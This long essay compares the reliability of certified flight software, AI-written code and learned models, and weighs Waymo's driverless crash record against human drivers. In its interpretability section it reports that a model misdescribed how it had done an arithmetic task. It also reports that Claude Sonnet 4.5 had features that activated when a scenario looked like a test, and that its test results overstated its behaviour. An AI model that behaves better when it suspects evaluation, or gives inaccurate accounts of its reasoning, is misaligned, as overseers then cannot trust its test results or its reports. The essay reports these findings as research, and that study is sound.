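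As far as is known, the code met its requirements. Boeing's engineers had assumed in their hazard analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted push, so they underrated the danger at the first step of the process. The later steps could then only confirm that the program matched a bad design. Moy and Ledinot's narrow claim still holds, but the broader one holds only if "failure" excludes software that does the wrong thing because its requirements specify it, a distinction passengers have no reason to care about. If a failure is a departure from specified *or expected* behaviour, certified software has contributed to at least two fatal crashes.

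The reverse-thrust function above has the same weakness. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. In Jackson's simplified account, the software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed on the water, its wheels did not turn, and the software kept reverse thrust blocked as the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. All four tests in the table would have passed, because they check only whether the code follows the rule about wheels, not whether an aircraft can be on the ground with its wheels still.

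According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. His evidence is incident reports and anecdote, since companies don't publish their internal data. It still suggests that certification is very good at making code match its requirements and less good at catching mistakes in the requirements.

Certified software isn't close to perfect either when non-fatal events are counted. Aviation Today (2010) describes a Boeing 777 that manoeuvred without a command from its pilots. The pilots regained control, and the FAA ordered all operators of the 777 to install upgraded software. Rushby estimates from such incidents that recent flight software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. This is about a hundred times the rate the rules allow for the worst failures, though most of the failures he counts did not cause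 a crash.

He also doubts that DO-178 alone explains the good record. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have done so for decades. Designs change slowly, and investigators look into every accident. A start-up that adopted the same guidelines for a delivery drone might get worse results. Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once came from pilots flying working aircraft into mountains, and warning systems that depend on software have largely ended such crashes.

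### When an update goes wrong

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, and several passengers went to hospital. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines four weeks later, identified a weakness in a computer that moves the aircraft's control surfaces. Solar flares could disrupt the computer when it ran software version L104 and, in the worst case, cause a movement violent enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem.

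Radiation can change a 0 in a computer's memory to a 1, and designers of flight computers have to allow for this (The SCSC Newsletter, 2026). Airbus dealt with it by refreshing the corrupted value so quickly that it has no time to affect the controls, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* For many aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software version. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, was astonished that the developers had introduced the fault while developing a system that they had already got right.

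Phone owners will find it less astonishing, since updates often break things that used to work, and this is one lesson from everyday software that does carry over. These accounts don't make clear whether L104 broke a requirement or its requirements had left out the protection. The cause of the JetBlue incident also remains uncertain, since a particle leaves no trace. In July 2026 *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

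The response was very different from what a phone owner would see. Airbus sent its alert on 28 November, and regulators in Europe and the United States issued emergency orders the same day. They acted on an unconfirmed suspicion after one incident in which no one died. Around 6,000 aircraft needed the change (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025) and could not carry passengers until they had it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the work at three hours and $255 in labour per aircraft, for about 550 aircraft in the United States.

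Certified software can also have ordinary, irritating bugs. In autumn 2026 the FAA reviewed one in the 737 MAX's flight management software, which helps pilots follow a planned route. The bug could switch off part of the automatic guidance when pilots abandoned a landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. The airline WestJet had encountered it in November 2024. The FAA decided the bug was not a safety risk because pilots keep full control and the cockpit displays clearly show what has happened.

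Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that this bug was one of many in the newer versions. U.S. airlines had avoided those versions for years, staying with one nearly a decade old. This fits the economic view fairly well. Certification focuses effort on failures that could kill people and allows others, so a long list of minor bugs in an aircraft is weak evidence that it is dangerous. The airlines also knew about the bugs and could refuse the update, which few buyers of consumer software can do.

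### Is AI changing the price?

If faults persist because removing them is expensive, cheaper ways to remove them should produce better software. AI could make this cheaper, because a language model can write both a program and a proof that the program is correct. The model doesn't have to be reliable. A small, conventional program checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so a bad proof wastes computing time but does not let a fault through.

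In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., September 2025), language models had to write programs and prove that they met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. Most of the tasks were much smaller than an operating-system kernel, but the models were also weaker than today's. Work that took the seL4 team 20 person-years may soon take a small fraction of that effort, which would make expense a weaker excuse for buggy software.

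Most AI-written code comes without a proof, however. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source programs. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in the changes that AI had helped to write as in those that people wrote alone. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and these models change a lot in a year, so the ratio may be quite different now. But the economic argument doesn't imply that cheaper code will be better, because a company that can add a feature for almost nothing may spend the savings on more features rather than on correctness.

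Cheap proofs would probably help consumer software more than aircraft. Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike outage both happened because a program read past the end of its data, and a proof can rule out that kind of fault. Flight software already has few such faults, and its remaining problems are mainly in the requirements. Shaw doubts that AI will easily supply requirements, because much of what a system needs to do depends on knowledge that experts have never written down. A model could prove in seconds that the reverse-thrust code matches its rule about turning wheels, but somebody would still have to realise that wheels don't always turn on a wet runway.

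## The view that learned models are a class of their own

The two previous views treat a learned model as one more piece of software, which its makers may or may not have spent enough on. Other people think learned models belong in a different category. They argue that engineers learned how to prevent and repair faults from programs that people wrote, and that training produces something so different that neither printer software nor airliner software is a good guide to it.

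David Manheim, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that AI is not software. Software trains and runs a model, but software also stores wedding photos, and people blame the photographer when the photos are bad. One reader objected that people sometimes do blame the camera's software. A few weeks later Manheim conceded that he had misstated his case and revised it with help from the researcher Abram Demski. He now used a reader's comparison, that AI is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. Chemists have no special insight into why someone quit their job, even though human bodies run on chemical reactions.

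Demski compares the shift from software to machine learning with the earlier shift from hardware to software. Every program exists as physical states of a machine, but an electronics enthusiast who therefore insisted that software is just hardware would not have foreseen the profession of programmer. Demski thinks machine learning is a shift of similar size. This is a claim about which concepts are useful, so we can test it by checking which expectations about software fail when people apply them to models.

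An essay that readers of the forum Hacker News debated in late 2025 lists several. The thread, copied on frontpage, has the title "Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI". The essay is for non-technical readers, who have learned that bugs can be disastrous but also that somebody can usually fix them. It says that these beliefs hold for ordinary programs and fail for models:

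- A fault sits in particular lines of code.
- Experts can find the cause by studying the program.
- A bug stays fixed once somebody has fixed it.
- The same input gives the same output.
- Developers can set out to meet a specification and succeed.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

According to the essay, a model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of much of its training data. One popular collection of text for training language models contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. Nobody knows everything in it or can trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it.

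Ordinary software can also fail because of data. CrowdStrike's outage began with a data file, and engineers traced the crash to a single missing value. When a pedestrian detector misses people at night, its developers can guess that it needed more night-time photographs in its training data, but they can't trace the miss to a single value.

A commenter on Manheim's first essay thought he had confused software with code. The commenter argued that software includes data as well as instructions, and that a model produces its answers entirely by running software. People don't write all software by hand or understand everything it does, and programs that generate random numbers are still programs. This seems correct as a point about definitions, and Manheim mostly accepts it in his second version.

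Whether a regulator calls a model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training) code or data matters less for certification than one might expect, because the usual way of checking them fails in either case. The aviation guidelines DO-178C already have a category for data that changes what a program does without changing its code, such as a configuration table, and the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider putting weights in this category. They reject the idea because developers can check a short table this way, but not a huge set of numbers that nobody can interpret.

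Experts cannot always find the cause of a fault in ordinary software. In a comment on Manheim's second version, a reader describes intermittent faults that could lie in the application, a driver, the firmware or the chip. Such faults can feel inscrutable, as models do. Programmers made them more manageable by dividing systems into layers that they could examine separately, and the reader thinks somebody may do the same for models. Manheim thinks this is possible but doubts it will happen.

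Several Hacker News readers disputed that fixes make software better. One had seen many people make code buggier while trying to fix it. The Airbus update that prompted the recall of thousands of A320s suggests this can happen even in certified software. Others replied that code in use for twenty years usually has fewer serious faults than new code, because users have run into them and programmers have removed them.

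I think the more important difference is how much a fix covers.

When CrowdStrike's programmers made Falcon check the length of its list, they stopped it from reading past the end under any rule, including rules not yet written, and an engineer can see this from the code. Developers who retrain a detector on more night-time photographs can show that it does better on the photographs they test, but they have no comparable reason to expect it to do better on all others. They have to test whether the retraining worked and whether it made the detector worse at anything else.

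### Does the same input give the same output?

Chatbots often answer the same question differently, and this is mostly deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and a program picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely word, which should make the answers identical. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that the answers still vary in practice.

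The main reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of people using the server varies. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can matter. For example, a computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. It gets 1,001 if it adds the two 0.4s first. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of its additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later word then depends on that choice.

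Engineers can prevent this by making the computer add in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did so and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but that the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS also let users fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, so that answers could be repeatable even above temperature zero.

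Slower computation remained an obstacle for a while. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) found that people used repeatable mode largely for debugging and verification. By June, the Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had built-in repeatability, with overhead its developers call minimal. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the slower calculations by padding batches to a fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) combines such engineering with verification to show, under stated assumptions, that a request gets the same result however the server batches it.

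So this belief can hold for models if someone makes the effort, and it doesn't always hold for ordinary programs. When a program runs on several computers at once, its behaviour may depend on which message arrives first. The 2025 essay acknowledges in a footnote that its claims about software don't hold in such cases.

Even random behaviour would not rule out safety. Willison (2025) quotes an engineer who points out that most branches of engineering have always worked with unreliable components, including human operators who make mistakes at a known rate. Software engineers are unusual because they have been able to expect the same result every time.

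Repeatability is also of limited use, since a detector that misses the same child in the same photograph every time is perfectly repeatable. The essay's stronger argument is that a small change to the input, such as a missing question mark, can greatly change a language model's answer. Fixing the seed makes a past failure easier to reproduce but doesn't help anyone predict new ones.

### Why requirements cannot be traced to weights

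Certifying flight software depends heavily on tracing between requirements and code. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. The mechanics' shortcut in the reverse-thrust program would count against its developer in this way.

A vision model has no equivalent of that program's single line. One weight may contribute to recognising people, bicycles and shadows, so no engineer can say which requirement it serves. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) estimate that a detector processing six images a second from one camera can have around 100 million weights. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, is a joint publication of the European regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. It describes machine learning as a new paradigm in which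 data and code, rather than code alone, drive a function.

Zietsman attributes much of the lack of traceability to randomness. He quotes the EASA report's description of the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic", and adds that a language model may answer identical inputs differently. But a detector with fixed weights can give the same output every time and still be untraceable, because nobody can interpret the weights.

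Engineers could instead try to trace requirements to the training data. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a requirement to recognise obstacles in urban surroundings. Every photograph taken in a city would trace to this requirement, so the link would not justify including any particular photograph. They suggest dividing "urban" into parts such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and tracing each photograph to one of them. This would expose gaps in the data, but it would not show what the model had learned from each photograph.

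Aravantinos and Diehl also explain why the problem is hard to solve. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into requirements as detailed as those for flight software, they could write the program themselves. Developers use learned models mostly where decades of such attempts have failed.

The difficulty therefore comes from the task at least as much as from the training. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a counterexample to the view that learned models are a class of their own. According to Zietsman, a large table specifies what the system should do, and engineers can verify mathematically that a learned model matches the table for every possible input. The table assumes perfect sensors, so the guarantee doesn't hold if they are faulty. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a case in between. The estimator's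 developers assign requirements to a description of the trained model instead of to lines of code. They have the advantage that a helicopter's weight can be measured.

### What is a pedestrian?

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives two rules that partly specify "pedestrian". The first is that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden. The second is that an object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't either. Neither rule settles the difficult cases. The rules also use words like "leg" and "arm", which nobody has fully defined in terms of pixels.

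Partial specifications are still useful. Developers can require that the model's answer stay the same when the picture moves one pixel to the right. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that they list poses, clothing, lighting and degrees of concealment, and state how far away the system must detect a person in each kind of situation. The list helps developers choose photographs and tests, but testers can check only what the developers thought to include.

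The 2025 essay overstates the difficulty of meeting a specification when it says that AI companies basically have a single lever, marked "better". Developers choose data and scoring methods for particular purposes, and they can keep training until a detector finds, say, 99% of the people in their test photographs. But they can't be sure in advance that they will reach that target. One practitioner interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described clients who sent clear requirements along with data that turned out to make those requirements basically impossible to meet.

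Even a successful detector will fail some tests, which Aravantinos and Diehl consider normal for the tasks people give such models. Existing standards are poorly suited to such failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the main safety standard for car electronics covers random errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software. Systematic errors have a definite cause that a design change can remove. The paper argues that learned models make both kinds of error, so the software standards of the time did not apply to them.

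The contrast is slightly overstated, since ordinary software also has a failure rate when its inputs vary randomly. But the white paper's practical suggestion that a specification for a learned model should state an acceptable error rate is sensible. Checking that rate requires test data that resemble real use. Such data are easier to collect for mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from carefully calibrated machines, than for street scenes, which have no such limits.

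### Why code coverage says so little

Coverage rules like the one for the reverse-thrust line work because conventional programs make many explicit decisions, and a test that reaches a new branch checks behaviour that earlier tests missed. A typical vision model's code has hardly any branches. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input could run 100% of such a program's code, so a developer could report full coverage after testing a single photograph of an empty road.

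These problems make learned models hardest to certify where failures would be most dangerous, but they do not block every use in aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a model can meet all the objectives for level D software, whose failure would only slightly reduce safety margins, because developers at that level do not have to trace or verify the detailed requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that others have since shown that a few applications, such as reading runway signs, are compatible up to level C.

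### How much can researchers read from a model?

If people could read a model's weights as they read code, much of this view would no longer hold. Interpretability researchers are trying to make that possible and have made progress. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of *features*, components that each tend to become active in response to a recognisable idea, and mapped which features influenced which.

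When the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features helped to produce the answer. In another test, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and computing its last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its response described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to the cause of a failure.

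The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the calculation, and the result took a person several hours to understand. AI may well reduce those hours, but explaining one answer after the fact is much easier than predicting all the others. Tracing finds the mechanics' shortcut because engineers must account for every line of code, whereas a partial map of a model can't rule out something similar in the rest.

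Developers can already use interpretability to improve their tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported finding features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active when a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed these features, the model sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that its ordinary test results had somewhat overstated how well it behaved. Aviation still has no substitute for tracing, however. EASA and Daedalean published their first report on the subject in 2020, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes tracing from a system's operating conditions down to its neural networks as a key challenge.

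### Which records carry over?

If learned models are a class of their own, crashes in printer software are weak evidence that a learned detector will miss people. Many crashes come from mistakes such as reading past the end of a list, which have no close counterpart in a set of weights. The good record of airliner software is also weak evidence that the detector will find people, because even equally careful makers cannot apply the same checks to its weights.

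Both records remain relevant to everything around the model. A self-driving car also has an operating system, device drivers and brake-control code, all of which can have ordinary faults and go through ordinary certification. Cima and colleagues point out that makers of graphics processors, which run many vision models, keep much of the chips' design secret, so outsiders struggle to gather the evidence a regulator would want.

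The view is more convincing as a warning against relying on other systems' records than as a way to predict failures. "Learned model" covers the collision-avoidance system with its complete table, a program that reads mammograms and a chatbot that will answer anything. A regulator who knows only that a system is a learned model can tell which kinds of evidence are likely to be missing, but very little about how often the system will fail.

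## The view that a system should be judged by its record in use

One way to find out how often a system fails is to count its failures in use. People who hold this view think that once a self-driving car has driven enough miles, it matters little whether it is more like a printer or an airliner. States license human drivers after a test of less than an hour, without verifying how their brains work, and take the licence away if they drive badly enough. Doctors face harder exams and years of supervised work, but no medical board can inspect how a surgeon's brain decides where to cut. On this view, we should compare a learned system with the people it would replace and prefer whichever does less harm.

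Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, argued in July 2026 that self-driving cars should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The exam is the weakest part of the comparison with people. A short driving test works for humans because the examiner can assume abilities the test doesn't measure. A teenager who can merge and park will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. A learned model's success at one task is a poorer guide to its success at another, as people found when they watched Llama-2 follow three football players. The view therefore depends mostly on counting outcomes.

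### How reliable are people?

The standard set by human reliability is higher than it may seem. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), alyssavance argued that machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance, while driving demands good performance in the worst case. The best models read handwritten digits correctly about 99.9% of the time. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in 10 billion kills someone. The essay makes the same calculation for cosmetic surgery, which kills about one healthy patient in 300,000. If a surgeon has 200 chances to kill the patient during an operation, about one in 60 million of those chances results in a death.

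Several readers objected that a misread digit is nothing like a death. One wrote that drivers make plenty of bad decisions but can correct most of them with another. Another pointed out that drivers can slow down when they see something they don't understand. Others gave some of the credit to the engineers who designed roads and vehicles around human mistakes.

These objections apply to machines too. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image gets another image a fraction of a second later, and a car can brake for something it can't identify. When the essay appeared, Google's self-driving project had been running for 13 years without a large-scale service. That project is now Waymo, and its cars have had about three crashes causing serious injury or death in 271 million miles without a human driver. If a car makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one such crash per nine billion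 decisions. No image classifier is right that often, so a car can evidently be far more reliable than its models are on single images. The essay was right that the required reliability is high and takes years of engineering to reach.

### Waymo's record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. A later count, through June 2026, covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate totals below follow from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

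| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

With only three crashes, luck could have affected the count a lot. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes. A fleet that averaged 8.8 would still have three or fewer about one time in 40, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more about as often. Compared with the 58 crashes expected of human drivers, this range is a reduction of 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, the numbers are larger, so the range is narrower, about 79% to 85%.

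The serious-injury count may also rise a little, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication.

### Where the human benchmark comes from

Nobody observed 58 serious crashes by human drivers on Waymo's routes. Waymo calculated that number in roughly these steps:

1. Take the crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, which excludes freeways, and divide by the miles those vehicles drove.
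2. Add crashes that nobody reported. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.
3. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the company look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

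The second step matters less than one might expect. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. An independent study shows that the choice of streets can matter more.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. To deal with the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines*, they filtered the self-driving crashes rather than adding unreported human ones. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

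The two sources give very different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's own crash rate is well below the human rate in both comparisons, by 90% on its own figures and by about 76% on theirs. The exact size of the difference is much less certain than its direction, and the 76% figure rests on only about five Waymo crashes.

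### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* calls this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with no one inside. That September, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and he or she died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

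Other people's driving seems to have started all three crashes, but they have to count because the benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about six. If Waymo had only two before July 2026, that is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths, and proving a low fatality rate takes a very long time.

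Individual cities also have too few crashes for a firm conclusion. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and with that expected number, there would be none about one time in seven by chance. Small counts can also mislead. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger and later count of injured cyclists is far below the human benchmark.

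### What the count leaves out

Critics quoted by Quartz want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo would struggle to hide crashes, since federal rules require it to report them and injured people tend to call the police or a lawyer. Its mileage figures are easier to doubt because it publishes them voluntarily, and even Teoh and colleagues had to use them. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to disguise an injury rate typical of human drivers.

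This view is harder to apply to Waymo's competitors. Most publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Tesla also removes the account of what happened from the crash reports it files, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) points out. A regulator needs the power to demand these records in order to judge systems by them.

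Waymo also chooses where it drives, keeping to streets it has mapped in advance in cities with little snow. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so it leaves out crashes in blizzards that Waymo avoids, but the match is imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore have driven more on slow streets, where crashes do less damage. It may also have driven more at night, which is riskier, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. A regulator in Minneapolis couldn't use these results to judge how the cars would handle winter there.

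The comparison omits some crashes that Waymo helped cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too.

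The contact rule applies equally to humans and Waymo, but stopping in the wrong place is Waymo's typical mistake. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been to blame. The car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping too readily or for too long. Still, only two of the 78 crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, so including them would barely change the totals. Cautious braking also doesn't seem to cause extra rear-end collisions overall, since Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark.

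Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

Finally, the average human driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A robotaxi often replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, but Waymo knows of no public data good enough for that comparison. It has compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human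 drivers in general and 90% fewer than those in recent models. The newer brakes and sensors on ordinary cars therefore explain little of the difference.

### A record of what, exactly?

A Waymo can request advice from staff when it encounters a confusing situation. The 271 million miles are therefore evidence about a whole service, including its models, conventional code, sensors, maps and staff. Some people conclude that the record doesn't count because the car isn't really driving itself. The staff's involvement hardly matters to a passenger, since the staff are part of the service, but it matters more to someone using the record to predict how another system will do. A company that bought the same models but employed fewer people to help them could not claim Waymo's record as its own.

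The software also changed while the miles accumulated. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling could hide a recent decline in safety behind years of good results, but subtracting the March totals from the June ones gives a rough check. Waymo had about 30 injury crashes in the second quarter of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 160, so its newest software did about as well as its older versions.

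A system's record can only be checked after the system has been used. On the day Waymo releases a new version, that version has driven no passengers, and it may behave differently from the versions that earned the record. A human driver with twenty clean years does not change so abruptly. Although Waymo has the best record of any company, it does not use its crash record to decide whether a release is safe enough. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests and analysis, and later checks that argument against the record.

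### Mistakes that a whole fleet shares

If a human driver misreads a road sign, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but cars running the same software may all misread it. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

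Shared faults make the past record a less reliable guide to the future, even though any crashes they caused are already in it. The confidence intervals above assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for separate encounters with cyclists or red-light runners but not for crashes caused by a bad update. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 55 serious crashes over its lifetime. An update that made one car in 70 crash seriously on the same morning would offset all of them. A good average over hundreds of millions of miles gives little information about the chance of such an event.

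### Medical devices without a mileage

Most medical AI has no count comparable to Waymo's. In 2025 Lee, Dai and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Those devices accounted for 182 recalls, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

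Manufacturers had recalled about 6% of the devices, but this isn't a failure rate like crashes per million miles, because nobody knows how many patients each device had assessed. A recall may follow a serious error or a minor one, and a device that nobody monitors closely may escape recall because nobody notices its mistakes. Such mistakes are much harder to notice than a car crash. If a program overlooks a small tumour, the patient may find out two years later, or may never connect the tumour with the program's error.

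Researchers can, however, organise a trial to count a system's successes and errors. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups of almost equal size. In one group, two radiologists read the mammograms, which is the usual practice. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system. The radiologists with AI found 338 cancers and the others found 262, with a similar rate of false alarms. The trial compared AI-supported reading directly with the usual practice, and it didn't require anyone to understand the model's weights.

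### Where counting works and where it can't

Waymo's record is persuasive because of the kind of harm involved. Human drivers in its cities are in injury crashes about four times per million miles, so a difference between their crash rate and Waymo's soon shows up. Police and insurers notice most of these crashes. Each one usually hurts only a few people, and society can learn from it and carry on. Millions of people drive the same streets, and their crash rate provides a benchmark. Reading mammograms has most of these features too, if someone tracks what later happens to the patients.

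The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first fatal crash, and anyone judging it only by deaths would have considered it perfectly safe until then. The record revealed the problem only after two crashes. A system that could release a dangerous pathogen or black out a continent might do far more harm than that in its first failure, so waiting for its record to reveal a problem would be too late.

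Some systems also do work that no person has ever done, such as watching every patient in a hospital at once, so there is no human record to compare them with. The owners of such a system could compare wards with and without it, as the Swedish researchers did with mammograms, but this would only measure harms common enough to appear during the trial. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance worries about AI that is almost always safe but fails catastrophically in conditions that nobody anticipated. Such a system would have an excellent record until those conditions arose.

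## How much testing can prove

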